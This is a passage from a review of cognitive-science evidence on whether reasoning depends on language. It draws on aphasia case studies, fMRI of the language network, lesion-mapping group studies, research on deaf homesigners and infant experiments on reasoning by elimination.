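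Forty people without brain damage each tried ten of the rules. Neither patient's score differed reliably from theirs, and differences this large would arise by chance about half the time or more. The comparison was not perfectly even, because the patients spread the work over many sessions, with about six rules at a time for G.S. and four for S.A., while the others did all ten in one sitting with a break. But S.A. was also more than 20 years older than most of the comparison group, whose average age was 55.

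The pattern puzzles came from a standard intelligence test. Each showed an array of shapes with one picture missing, and the men chose one of five pictures to fill the gap. S.A. scored 25 out of 30, higher than about 99% of people his age, and G.S. scored 26, higher than about 96% of people his age.

These scores are very strong evidence that a person can find abstract rules without being able to build or understand sentences. The men may still have lost some reasoning ability. G.S. has a graduate degree and had worked in cybersecurity, so he may have been even quicker at such puzzles before his stroke.

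### Locating the language network

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of brain cells by a few seconds. The language areas are in slightly different places in different people, often beside areas with other functions. If researchers average many brains, they can easily mistake one area for its neighbour.

Kean and colleagues therefore located the language network separately in each person. Everyone silently read sentences and lists of pronounceable made-up words. Only the sentences have meaning and grammar, so an area that responds more to them is probably processing language and not just letters or sounds. The researchers searched within five broad regions, mapped from 220 other people, and in each region picked the tenth of the tissue with the biggest difference between the two responses. They used half of the scans to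 pick these areas and the other half to measure their responses, because random noise would have made the responses look bigger than they were if the same scans had been used for both.

The researchers located the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas active in many kinds of difficult task, by having people remember the positions of four or eight squares in a grid. They counted areas that responded more to eight squares as part of the network.

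In the scanner, each reasoning task had two versions, one of which took more reasoning. In the number task, people first searched for a rule over eight lists, and then a diagram showed them the rule and they applied it to two more lists. In the pattern task, they picked the odd one out of four pictures. An easy set might have three copies of one shape and one different shape, which people can spot at a glance.

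The third task used syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In an easy one, the first premise is that the block is not yellow if it is large, the second is that it is large, and the conclusion is that it is not yellow. This form is called *modus ponens*, and one only has to apply the "if" sentence. In a hard one, called *modus tollens*, the first premise is the same, but the second is that the block is yellow, and the conclusion is that it is not large. To see that this follows, one can suppose that the block is large. It would then not be yellow, but it is yellow, so the supposition must be wrong. The researchers also included conclusions that do not follow. For example, a block that is not yellow need not be large, because it could be small and blue.

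### What responded in the scanner

The next table shows how strongly the language network responded, as a percentage change in the signal compared with looking at a fixed point.

| Comparison | People scanned | Response in the simpler condition | Added response in the other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences instead of made-up words | 29 | 0.74 | 1.55 |
| Finding a rule instead of applying it | 17 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
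| Hard instead of easy syllogisms | 23 | 1.94 | −0.04 |
| Hard instead of easy patterns | 17 | −0.22 | 0.15 |

Among the reasoning tasks, only finding a rule produced a statistically reliable increase in the language areas' response, about a sixth of the increase for reading sentences. Even while people were searching for a rule, their language areas responded less (0.40 in total) than when they read meaningless made-up words. The reason for the small increase is unclear, but people may sometimes name a rule, such as "reverse", when they think they have found it. If so, words would occasionally help with a task that S.A. can do while hardly able to produce any.

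The increase of 0.15 for patterns could be due to chance, but with 17 people, the true increase could also be as large as the one for finding rules. The scans do rule out a response to patterns anywhere near as strong as the one to sentences.

The multiple demand network responded strongly to finding rules and to hard patterns, so the language network's low activity can't be explained by the puzzles being too easy to activate anything. The multiple demand network did not respond more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones, although people were slower and less accurate on the hard ones. A search of the whole brain found other frontal and parietal areas that did respond more to the hard ones. A follow-up study, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, describes a set of frontal areas for such reasoning that is separate from both the language network and the multiple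 demand network. Different kinds of reasoning therefore seem to depend on different parts of the brain, so evidence about number rules may not apply to syllogisms.

### Whether deduction is separate too

The evidence is weakest for deduction. S.A. and G.S. could not attempt the syllogisms because they could not reliably understand the sentences. The evidence that they can still deduce things comes from the pattern puzzles, which mix induction (guessing the rule) with deduction (ruling out the pictures that break it).

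The number puzzles arguably involve some deduction too. If the rule were "put a 7 in front", the right answer for 8, 6, 3 would be 7, 8, 6, 3. The tester says that answer is wrong, so that is not the rule. This argument has the same form as the hard syllogism about the yellow block. However, a solver might notice a mismatch and try something else without explicitly drawing the conclusion. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need a purely deductive test that uses no words.

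The scans did test syllogisms, but comparing hard ones with easy ones could hide the use of language. The language network's response to easy syllogisms was 1.94, not far below the 2.29 for ordinary sentences. Subtracting the response to easy syllogisms from the response to hard ones cancels out any language activity they share. If people worked through both kinds in English, with about the same amount of silent talk, the difference would still be close to zero.

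Kean and colleagues answer that people have to read a syllogism before they can reason about it. Sentences of similar length without logic produced a similar response, so reading alone could account for the activity. There is also reason to doubt that people solved the hard syllogisms in English. These seem to need extra steps, such as supposing that the block is large and finding a contradiction. If people took those steps in English sentences, the language areas should have responded more to the hard syllogisms than to the easy ones. Based on the published statistics, any real increase is unlikely to exceed about 0.2, an eighth of the added response to sentences. The scans are less informative about a step that both forms share, such as understanding what "if" commits one to. This limitation hardly affects the number and pattern tasks, because the language areas stayed close to their resting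 level even in the easy versions.

Language areas normally respond less to sentences full of made-up words than to real ones, but they responded equally to syllogisms with real words and with nonsense words, such as "If the tep is ag". Kean and colleagues suggest that people treated "block" and "tep" alike as placeholders and worked out the structure of the sentence, which other brain areas then used for the reasoning. In an interview quoted by the McGovern Institute (2025), Fedorenko called the language network "a glorified parser" and said the thinking happens outside it. The equal responses fit that description, but they don't show directly that other areas received the structure.

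#### Disrupting the brain during deduction

Researchers can use brain stimulation to test verbal deduction in people who can read. Coetzee, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, used magnetic pulses to temporarily reduce activity in part of Broca's area, a left frontal region long associated with grammar. Their 15 participants judged whether two sentences described the same situation. Some pairs depended on who did what to whom, as in "Y gave X to Z" and "X was given to Z by Y". Others depended on logic; for example, saying that Z is false if X or Y is true is equivalent to saying that X and Y are both false if Z is true.

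After the pulses, people did worse on the pairs about who did what to whom, but not on the logical pairs. This result is useful because it concerns deduction from written sentences, which the patients could not do. But the study was small and disrupted only one part of the language network. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that the network's parts do similar work and that damage to one rarely causes severe or lasting language loss, so deduction might have relied on the parts that still worked. When the researchers stimulated a frontal area associated with deduction, scores on the logical pairs fell, but not reliably.

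Other studies found the opposite. Coetzee and colleagues describe scans by Reverberi and others in which Broca's area became active just as people drew a conclusion. Fedorenko and colleagues think much of the confusion about this region arises because researchers define brain areas by their position rather than by what they do in each person. If so, Reverberi's team may have picked up a neighbouring area that handles general effort. That is plausible, but confirming it would take new scans of the same task, with the language network located in each person.

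There is also some evidence that left frontal areas contribute to reasoning when people already have an opinion. Tsujii and colleagues found that stimulating a nearby area made people worse at syllogisms whose conclusions they already believed, but not at those whose conclusions they disbelieved, which removed their usual bias towards believable conclusions. Kean's syllogisms could not reveal such an effect because people have no prior beliefs about whether a block is yellow. Kean and colleagues say that future studies should include arguments set in everyday situations.

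Damage to the right side of the brain can also impair deduction, even though the language network is mostly on the left. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, tested 247 patients with damage to only one side of the brain. Some of the deduction questions had no definite answer. For example, if Sarah is smarter than both Diane and Heather, we can't tell whether Diane is smarter than Heather. Patients with right frontal damage did worse on these questions than patients with left frontal damage, but the two groups did not differ reliably on questions with a definite answer. The researchers linked a right frontal network to deduction, analogies and pattern puzzles.

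This supports the view that deduction requires more than language areas, but it doesn't fully match the scans. In their 2024 summary, Kean and colleagues placed the areas for syllogisms in the left frontal lobe, and two smaller studies of brain damage also linked some deduction to the left side. Researchers have better evidence that deduction uses areas outside the language network than about which areas carry it out.

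### Arithmetic, computer code and other people's minds

Before the study of S.A. and G.S., Fedorenko and colleagues had made a broader argument based on other kinds of thinking. They consider the language network the right place to look for verbal thought because it responds to language in any form, whether people are listening, reading, watching signing, speaking or writing. It responds more to lists of real words than to lists of made-up ones, and more to sentences than to lists of words. So if people used words or grammar to think, even without experiencing inner speech, this network should respond.

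According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the language network shows little activity while people do arithmetic, hold information in memory, read computer code or work out what someone else is thinking. Arithmetic and reading code activate the multiple demand network. Reasoning about other people activates a different set of areas, which they call the theory of mind network. In *Intuitive physical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues extended the argument to judgements about how objects behave.

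Computer code is a particularly good test because it resembles language. It has strict rules for combining symbols, and languages such as Python borrow English words like "if" and "return". *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference* reports that reading code overlaps with formal logic in frontal and parietal areas. It also describes a popular view that programmers reuse brain mechanisms for language, citing evidence that people who learn a second language easily also tend to learn programming easily. But if something with words and a grammar can leave the language network largely quiet, a sentence-like structure isn't enough to make a thought linguistic.

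Fedorenko and colleagues add evidence that good language does not guarantee good reasoning. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, have some degree of intellectual disability, but their grasp of words and sentence structure is close to typical. This supports the view that the two abilities are separate, but it doesn't bear on whether reasoning needs language, since reasoning could require both language and other abilities.

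The language network can be active even during tasks that involve no words. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) cites a 2021 study of how people understand events without words, whose title describes the network as "recruited but not required". People may, for example, silently describe a picture while they look at it. Activity in the language areas therefore doesn't show that a task depends on them.

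Some researchers also question the focus on the language network. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) names Murphy and Woolnough, who think this research relies too heavily on fMRI, and Forkel and Hagoort, who question whether one can separate language from its uses at all. On a related view, words are represented across much of the brain, and the so-called language areas are hubs that coordinate this activity. Low activity in those hubs would then be weaker evidence that someone is thinking without words.

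The patients' scores lend a little support to the view that single words are spread widely across the brain, since both men still understood dozens of words despite extensive damage to their language areas. But they had lost most of their grammar, so even if that view is right, it is hard to see how either man could have used full sentences to reason through the puzzles.

Because fMRI is slow, it could also miss a short burst of activity in the language areas, and Kean and colleagues accept that electrodes placed inside the brain might detect one. But even if healthy people briefly use words when they solve these puzzles, S.A. and G.S. show that people can solve them without a working language network. Kean and colleagues also think the opposing evidence, which comes from group correlations and from experiments that keep inner speech busy, is too ambiguous to show that people think in words.

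They offer a possible reason for the brain to keep logic and language apart. Logic needs exact relationships, which ordinary sentences often leave unclear. "All the blocks are not yellow" could mean that none of the blocks is yellow or only that some are not, and a conclusion that follows from one reading may not follow from the other. People usually guess which meaning a speaker intends, but a system for checking arguments would need the meaning to be settled before it starts.

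In a 2025 preprint, Kean and colleagues wrote that their results "establish" that language does not underpin logical inference. In the published version they wrote "suggest" and limited the claim to mature brains. Fedorenko and colleagues cite scans of young children in which the language areas are already separate from areas for reasoning, which makes it less likely that children first reason with the language network and later switch to other areas. But the evidence that the language areas are specialised goes back only to about age four, when most children have been using words for years.

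## Group studies in which worse language goes with worse reasoning

S.A. and G.S. reasoned well despite profound aphasia, but they are only two people, and language loss that severe is rare. Studies of dozens of stroke patients often find that people with worse language also reason worse, even on puzzles without words. Juliana Baldo, Nina Dronkers and their colleagues in California ran several of the most detailed studies and conclude that language supports complex reasoning.

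### Sorting cards when the rule keeps changing

Their first study, in 2005, used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Each card shows one to four shapes in one colour, such as two red triangles. The person has to match it to one of four key cards without knowing whether colour, shape or number counts, and the tester says only "correct" or "incorrect". After a set number of cards, the tester changes the rule without warning. The person has to notice that the old rule no longer works, drop it and look for the new one.

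The team tested 41 people who had had a stroke on either the left or right side of the brain. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, a 2015 paper by the same team, recounts that people with worse language did worse at sorting, and that their understanding of speech best predicted how well they sorted. Language scores did not predict how well they copied patterns with coloured blocks, which takes good vision but little reasoning. This makes it less likely that the patients with the worst language had simply lost every ability.

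In a second experiment, healthy people sorted the cards while saying "na na na", which makes it hard to talk to oneself. They also did worse, which brain damage cannot explain. The result suggests that people often talk themselves through the test, which fits the claim that words are a useful tool. But Kean and colleagues point out that repeating syllables mainly occupies brain areas for producing and hearing speech, not the areas that handle words and grammar.

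The 2015 paper repeated the card-sorting study with 81 people who had had strokes on the left side of the brain, 17 of whom had also taken part in 2005. The 46 people with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 out of six possible rounds, and the 35 without aphasia completed 4.4. Comprehension correlated with the number of rounds completed at 0.46, so it accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Naming, fluency and the ability to repeat sentences did not reliably predict sorting performance.

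Someone who understands little speech might fail because they didn't understand the instructions. The team answers that all but one person completed at least one round, so nearly everyone understood the task. This is a fair answer, since the tester doesn't tell people without aphasia that the rule will change either.

### Matrix puzzles and maps of brain damage

In *Is Relational Reasoning Dependent on Language?*, Baldo, Bunge and colleagues (2010) studied 107 people with left-hemisphere strokes, 78 of whom had aphasia. The patients attempted Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, pattern puzzles like those S.A. and G.S. solved, but with six choices each. The researchers separated 17 problems that people can solve by eye, such as continuing a set of stripes, from 10 that require combining two or more changes. For example, the top row might show a white circle and a black circle, and the bottom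 row a white square and a gap. The missing piece is a black square, because colour changes from left to right and shape changes from top to bottom.

On problems that people can solve by eye, patients with aphasia scored 91% and those without it scored 97%. On problems that combine changes, the scores were 44% and 73%, where guessing would give 17%. The gap was still larger on the combining problems after the researchers adjusted for age, education, time since the stroke and the total amount of damage. However, these problems were harder for everyone, and any general loss of ability may show up more on harder problems. The severity of aphasia correlated with scores on both kinds, at 0.54 for combining changes and 0.41 for matching by eye. The difference between these correlations was not quite statistically significant.

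The researchers then used lesion-symptom mapping to find which brain damage went with low scores. They traced each patient's damage on a scan and fitted it to a standard brain divided into tiny cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they compared the scores of patients with damage there to those of patients without it, as long as each group had at least ten people. Testing thousands of voxels will produce some differences by chance. To allow for this, they shuffled the scores among the patients 1,000 times and noted the largest difference anywhere in the brain each time. They accepted a difference in the unshuffled scores only if it was bigger than about 95% of these chance results.

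Low scores on combining changes were associated with damage to the left middle and superior temporal gyri, two folds on the side of the brain that are important for language, and to a smaller parietal area. Low scores on matching by eye were associated with damage further back, in areas that process vision. Baldo and colleagues take this as evidence that people used language for the first kind of problem and vision for the second. The difference in location also weakens the objection about difficulty, because if one task were only a harder version of the other, both should depend on much the same areas. But Baldo and colleagues concede that language and reasoning might rely on "distinct but overlapping networks" in the temporal lobe. All the strokes were on the left, so they could not look for areas on the right. Few patients had damage at the very front or back of the brain.

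### Putting pictures in order

The 2015 paper also compared two picture tests in 60 people with left-hemisphere strokes. In picture completion, participants pointed to what was missing from a drawing, such as a number on a keypad. In picture arrangement, which takes more reasoning, they put drawings in order to tell a story. They also matched photographs of faces.

| Test | 37 people with aphasia | 23 people without aphasia |
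|---|---|---|
| Picture arrangement | 35% | 61% |
| Picture completion | 49% | 69% |
| Matching faces | 81% | 84% |

After the team allowed for age, education, time since the stroke and amount of damage, only the difference in picture arrangement was reliable. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a reliable result on one test and an unreliable result on the other do not establish that the two differ. The raw gaps on the two picture tests were 26 and 20 percentage points. By the test's age norms, more people with aphasia were severely impaired at completion (19%) than at arrangement (14%). Comprehension correlated with picture arrangement at only 0.27.

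### People who understand very little

Varley's patients kept single words and may also have kept fairly good inner speech, so Baldo's team thinks people with Wernicke's aphasia provide a better test. These people speak fluently but often without meaning, and they have great trouble understanding others. The team speculates that their inner speech is probably disordered too.

The card-sorting data included five people with Wernicke's aphasia and two with a similar disorder in which people can repeat words better. None of the seven completed more than one round, while 70% of the whole group completed at least two. If people often reasoned well after losing comprehension, we might expect at least one of the seven to have done so. But these types of aphasia typically follow damage towards the back of the language areas, so the seven may all have lost the same neighbouring tissue. One person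 with Wernicke's aphasia may also be an exception, having scored 70% on picture arrangement. The team classed this score as moderately impaired, although people without aphasia averaged 61%.

The matrix results are a problem for the idea that inner speech protects reasoning. In 2015 the team wrote that patients with severe agrammatism do relatively well on its reasoning tasks. Yet in Baldo and colleagues' 2010 study, people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is halting and often ungrammatical, solved the visual problems well but scored close to chance on the others. If better inner speech were enough to preserve reasoning, they should have done better on those problems. S.A. and G.S., by contrast, scored above most people their age on a similar test.

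The team also suggests that some tasks need language more than others. P.H., the man with severe agrammatism who could work out second-order false beliefs, did very badly on tests of planning and control that included card sorting. Success on one kind of reasoning therefore doesn't show that someone can do every kind. This explanation is harder to extend to S.A. and G.S., because finding number rules also requires forming a hypothesis, using feedback and giving up a rule that fails.

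### How close the link is

Results differ across other studies on how closely language and non-verbal ability go together. In *Unravelling nonverbal cognitive performance in acquired aphasia* (2009), language accounted for about a quarter of the variation in non-verbal scores among 136 people. Marinelli, Spaccavento and colleagues (2017), in *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia*, found a closer link in 189 people with global aphasia. Scores on one language test accounted for 43% of the variation in non-verbal ability, and scores on another accounted for 60%.

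Even so, about a third of Marinelli's patients had largely kept their non-verbal abilities. Of these 65 patients, 56% (about 36 people) scored in the normal range on logical reasoning and control of their own behaviour, so severe aphasia and normal scores on simple reasoning tests can occur together fairly often. They can't be counted as 36 more cases like S.A., because the tests were simple and the group of 65 had kept more language than the other patients. The group got 38% or 48% of comprehension items right, depending on the test, compared with 9% or 18% in the group with the worst non-verbal scores.

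Some smaller studies found no link. Marinelli and colleagues describe work by Nancy Helm-Estabrooks, who found that the severity of aphasia did not usually predict non-verbal ability in 13 patients, and found no correlation in another 34. Van Mourik and others studied 17 people with global aphasia and found no relation between their non-verbal ability and how well they understood speech. These results are weak evidence against the larger studies. With 13 patients, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be statistically reliable, so a study that size could easily miss a link as strong as the one Baldo's team found for card sorting.

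A review by Fonseca and others covered 47 studies with 1,710 patients. In 61% of the studies, people with aphasia scored lower than healthy people on most non-verbal tests. According to Marinelli and colleagues, the review also found that people with aphasia did about as well as people who had brain damage without aphasia. This finding conflicts with Baldo's comparisons and suggests that some of the impairment comes from the stroke rather than from the loss of language.

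The link extends to abilities that seem to need little language. In *Modality-specific sustained attention deficits in aphasia* (2025), people with more severe aphasia did worse on most tests of sustained attention, though not on the one that used non-verbal sounds. *Non-Verbal Working Memory in Post-Stroke Motor Aphasia*, a pilot study from the same year, reports that patients whose aphasia mainly affected speaking were worse than a comparison group at remembering touches and positions, although the groups did not differ in general intellectual level. Trouble with attention or memory could make it harder to sort cards or solve matrices even if reasoning did not depend on words.

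If language supports reasoning, treating aphasia might also improve reasoning. Marinelli and colleagues retested 20 patients after about four months of speech therapy. Scores rose by 13 percentage points on reasoning and control and by 21 on attention, but hardly at all on memory. However, the study had no untreated group, and therapy began about three months after the stroke, when many patients still improve without treatment.

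### Damage to neighbouring areas

Kean and colleagues attribute the correlations to the layout of the brain. Because the language areas lie beside areas with other functions, a bigger stroke tends to do more harm to both language and reasoning, even if neither depends on the other. In Baldo's study of picture tests, strokes were much bigger in the patients with aphasia, who had lost an average of 136 cubic centimetres of tissue, compared with 32 for the patients without aphasia. Baldo's team corrected for total damage, but two strokes of the same size can destroy different areas.

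Suppose again that ten patients have damage to two neighbouring patches of brain, one needed only for language and the other only for reasoning. This time, a stroke can partly damage a patch. In the first nine patients, the stroke damaged both patches about equally. In the tenth, it destroyed the language patch and barely touched the reasoning patch.

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
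|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language score (of 10) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Reasoning score (of 10) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

The two scores correlate at 0.65, so language accounts for 43% of the variation in reasoning, as it did for non-verbal ability on one of Marinelli's tests. A doctor could use this correlation to predict that most patients with poor language will reason poorly. But it is not evidence that losing language made them reason poorly, because in this example language loss never impaired anyone's reasoning.

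Patient 10 proves that a person can reason well without language, but not how often this happens or whether language would have helped. Comparing patient 10 with patient 2 is more informative, because both have the same slight damage to the reasoning patch. They reason equally well, although patient 2 has almost perfect language and patient 10 has none. Researchers who know how much of each patch every patient has lost can make this comparison across a group.

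Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, did something similar with 80 patients. They used scans of healthy people to work out how likely each voxel was to belong to the language network or the multiple demand network. They used these probabilities to estimate how much of each network a patient had lost. They also estimated how far each patient's ability to solve new problems had fallen since the injury, by comparing current scores with those expected from the patient's age and earlier ability.

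Patients with more damage to the multiple demand network had lost more problem-solving ability, with a correlation of 0.30. For damage to the language network, the correlation was close to zero. The language measure was sensitive enough to detect some effects, since damage to the language network did predict how many words patients could produce in a minute. But the study excluded people with obvious aphasia, so it cannot show what happens when someone loses most of their language. Baldo's argument depends on patients with that degree of loss.

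Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022), in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, argue that maps made one voxel at a time can mislead because damage tends to follow typical shapes, so some areas are usually lost together. If only one of those areas matters for reasoning, the map can mark the others as well. Baldo's maps might therefore show temporal language areas because strokes that damage them often also damage another area that matters for reasoning.

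Cipolotti and colleagues gave a harder version of Raven's matrices to 227 patients and used a method designed to correct for this problem. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people, especially if the damage was on the right. Damage to the multiple demand network made no difference, contrary to Woolgar's result, so it remains unclear which areas matter most. This study also left out people with language impairments. Its patients with damage outside the frontal lobes scored normally, unlike Baldo's patients with temporal damage and aphasia. Temporal damage may harm reasoning only when it also harms language, as Baldo would expect, or Baldo's patients may just have had larger strokes.

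A newer study, *Structural correlates of aphasia severity, cognitive impairment, and outcome after stroke* (Haldin, Lœvenbruck and colleagues, 2026), did include people with aphasia. The researchers tested 72 of them within two months of a stroke and analysed all the damaged voxels together. More severe aphasia went with damage to language pathways, and poor planning and control went with damage to networks for controlling behaviour. One would expect this if the same stroke often caused two separate problems. However, the researchers gave planning and control a single grade from 0 to 3, using different tests for different patients, and some of those tests require words.

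A better test would measure the damage to both networks in people with every degree of aphasia, including those who understand almost nothing, and give them the same non-verbal reasoning problems. *Uncovering hidden pathways* (2026) describes measurements of both networks in people with aphasia, although the aim was to explain their speech. Among patients with equal damage to the areas for reasoning, those with less language should still reason worse than the others if Baldo is right, but about as well if damage to neighbouring brain areas accounts for the correlations.

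## Reasoning in people who grew up without full access to a language

Adults with aphasia learned to reason before they lost language, so even cases as clear as G.S.'s cannot test the acquisition claim (that children need language to form some concepts or patterns of inference). To test it, researchers need to study people who lacked language early in life.

Some deaf children grow up without full access to a language. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, estimate that 90 to 95% of deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language. Without a suitable school nearby, these children may never learn one. Children in this situation usually invent a system of gestures, called homesign, to communicate with their families. Homesign has some regularities that resemble grammar, so homesigners do not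 lack language completely. But their relatives only partly share the system and never use it with each other.

### Exact numbers

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29 (*Number without a language model*, 2011). They all had jobs and could identify money and compare its value. In one task, they had unlimited time to show how many items were on a card, with up to 20 items per card. They were always right for one, two or three items, but only 44% of the time for larger numbers. Their wrong answers were usually close.

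In other tasks they had to lay out as many disks as the experimenter had, or knock on her fist as many times as she had knocked on theirs. The table shows how often each group got the number exactly right.

| Group | One to three items | More than three items |
|---|---|---|
| 4 homesigners | 93% | 33% |
| 4 hearing Spanish speakers without schooling | 100% | 91% |
| 2 deaf users of American Sign Language | 100% | 94% |

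Lack of schooling cannot explain the homesigners' difficulty, because the Spanish speakers had not been to school either. Deafness and unclear instructions also cannot explain it, because the experimenter knew no sign language and explained the tasks to the deaf signers with the same gestures. Poor short-term memory is an unlikely explanation too. *Generating a Lexicon Without a Language Model* (Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, 2013) found that homesigners remembered gestures for objects, actions and attributes as well as other Nicaraguans remembered words or signs for them.

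The homesigners did understand that a set has a definite number. The experimenter put objects in a box, held up that many fingers, and then either stirred the objects, removed one, or doubled them. The homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time when the number stayed the same, and never when it changed. They seem to have lacked a reliable way to work out how many objects were in a large set. They could have matched the disks perfectly by placing one of their own beside each of the experimenter's, which takes no words. Instead they kept track on their fingers, and got 61% of the larger sets right. None of them used fingers to keep track of the knocks.

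A memorised list of number words gives people a reliable way to count, though Spaepen and colleagues leave open whether other parts of language also matter, or whether tally marks or an abacus would work as well. A larger study, *Numerosity and number signs in deaf Nicaraguan adults*, compared 30 deaf and 10 hearing people and also concluded that living among people who count is not enough. S.A., by contrast, could still do sums after losing most of his grasp of number words. These results suggest that people may need counting words to learn exact large numbers but can later calculate without them.

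### What other people wrongly believe

Gagne and Coppola tested whether four Nicaraguan homesigners understood false beliefs. These were probably the same four people as in the earlier study, since both groups had three men and one woman, and the youngest and oldest were each six years older in the later study. The researchers compared them with eight hearing Spanish speakers who had little or no schooling and six deaf people who had helped create Nicaraguan Sign Language as children, after a school in Managua brought them together.

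The test used almost no language, because the participants first made the mistake themselves. Each person saw plates with one, two and four cookies, chose the plate with four, and discovered that those cookies were ceramic. The participant could then win a little money by predicting which plate a newcomer would choose. In another version, a matchbox contained a key, and the participant predicted whether the newcomer would match the box with something to light or something to unlock.

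None of the homesigners passed the cookie test or the matchbox test. Of the six signers, three passed the cookie test and one passed the matchbox test. Of the eight Spanish speakers, four passed the cookie test and three passed the matchbox test. The homesigners remembered the trick, because they predicted that the newcomer would choose the two real cookies, whereas someone who had forgotten it would have picked the plate with four and passed. They also did as well as the other groups at working out how an object looks from the other side of a table, and they knew that a face-down photograph of a toy duck would still show the duck after a truck had taken the duck's place.

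These results are weaker evidence for the role of language than the results on number. Half of the Spanish speakers failed the cookie test although they had heard Spanish from birth, so language alone does not guarantee success. Schooling or a wider social life may also matter. Four people picked at random from the twelve homesigners and Spanish speakers would all have failed that test about one time in seven. Gagne and Coppola also acknowledge that hearing people ran the study. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they don't, so the homesigners may have assumed that the newcomer already knew about the cookies.

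Gagne and Coppola describe an earlier study of Nicaraguan signers that provides better evidence. The first group of signers used few verbs such as "think" and "know", and they passed false-belief tests less often than later signers, who used more of these verbs. Both groups were deaf and belonged to a signing community, so isolation is a less likely explanation for the difference. The first group also improved over two years as they encountered more of these verbs. However, Gagne and Coppola retested five of these signers after about ten years and found no improvement on the cookie and matchbox tests, so the benefit may depend on the task.

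### Spatial relations and visual puzzles

Gentner, Özyürek and colleagues studied deaf children in Istanbul who had learned neither Turkish nor a sign language (*Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition*, 2013). Five of them described short videos in gesture. They often showed what an object was moving towards, but only 3% of their gestured sentences showed where it ended up in relation to something else, such as on top of a bus, compared with 28% of hearing children's spoken sentences.

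The researchers then gave 13 deaf and 13 hearing children a game with two boxes, each with three shelves and a card on each shelf. One card in each box had a star on its back. The child watched the experimenter put the star card on a shelf in one box, then had to find the star card on the same shelf in the other. The experimenter used no spatial words. The deaf children chose correctly 45% of the time and the hearing children 74%, while guessing would give 33%. When the cards had patterns that suggested a wrong match, the scores were 42% and 54%. The deaf children were also worse at remembering where the first card had gone, but this doesn't fully explain their lower scores, because they still did worse on the trials where they remembered it.

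To make the groups comparable, the researchers had selected hearing children who scored about the same as the deaf children on a test of mentally fitting shapes together. But the deaf children were eight months older on average, so they may have been somewhat behind for their age in other ways too. Only two of the deaf children had taken part in the video study, so the researchers had to assume that the other 11 also lacked gestures for spatial relations. Gentner and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that missing spatial language caused the low scores.

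An experiment with hearing preschoolers avoids these problems. Children who heard "top", "middle" and "bottom" during the same game did better than children who heard only "here", and they still did better a few days later, when nobody used the spatial words. This is good evidence that children can learn to notice a relation from hearing words for it, though they might also have learned to notice it in another way.

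The developmental half of *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* describes a more extreme case, a woman the researchers call Chelsea. She was born deaf and had no language or schooling until she was 32. Her family said she had communicated by pointing and miming. After getting hearing aids and lessons, she learned many words but very little grammar, and said things like "The frogs are the boy holding."

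Between the ages of 32 and 41, Chelsea took some of the tests that Baldo's team had used with stroke patients. She got all the matrix puzzles that people can solve by eye right, but only 20% of those that require combining changes, little better than guessing. She was average or better at finding the missing part of a drawing and at copying block patterns, but could not arrange pictures to tell a story.

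Baldo's team argues that missing school would have lowered all of Chelsea's scores, and points out that her parents scored normally even though they had left school after the sixth and ninth grades. But even six years of school is far more than none. Gagne and Coppola avoided picture sequences with homesigners because understanding them takes experience with books, so Chelsea's trouble with the picture stories may tell us little about her reasoning. Her matrix scores are harder to explain this way, though school also gives people practice with diagrams.

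S.A. did very well on similar puzzles although he could hardly name anything. Chelsea could produce far more words but did much worse, so the number of words a person can currently produce cannot explain the difference. Growing up with language may explain it, but so may the schooling and conversation that came with it.

### Infants who reason by elimination

Infants have not yet learned much language, but most live among people who talk to them, so studies of infants avoid the problem of isolation. Researchers have asked whether infants can reason by elimination, also called the disjunctive syllogism (either P or Q is true, P is false, so Q is true).

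In *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, Cesana-Arlotti, Kovács and Téglás (2020) showed 24 infants aged 14 months films in which a hand repeatedly chose a toy car over a ball. Screens then covered both toys except for their tops, which looked identical. The ball came out briefly and went back, so an infant could work out that the other toy was the car. The infants looked for 10 seconds on average when the hand took the ball and 6.9 seconds when it took the car, as if they were surprised that it took the ball. In a control experiment, other infants first saw the hand take the car when there was no ball to choose. These infants looked longer when the hand later took the car, so the ball's movement alone did not explain the result.

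*Precursors of logical reasoning* used similar films with infants of 12 and 19 months. The infants' pupils widened and they looked towards the hidden object just when they could work out what it was. According to *Seeing inferences*, adults' eyes show similar signs of inference.

Feiman, Mody and Carey (2022), in *The development of reasoning by exclusion in infancy*, offer a simpler explanation. An infant might remember that there was a car and a ball, see where the ball is, and match the remaining toy to the remaining place. The infant doesn't need the concepts "or" or "not" to do this, because they never consider that the hidden toy might be the ball.

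Feiman and colleagues hid a ball in one of two buckets and showed the child that one bucket was empty. Infants of 14 months chose the correct bucket 44% of the time and those of 17 months 51%, no better than guessing. In an earlier study, children of 23 months chose correctly 79% of the time. The researchers then made the task less distracting and added a different one, in which children had to work out which block made a toy light up. Across these experiments, infants failed at 15 months, had some success at 17 months and succeeded reliably by 20 months.

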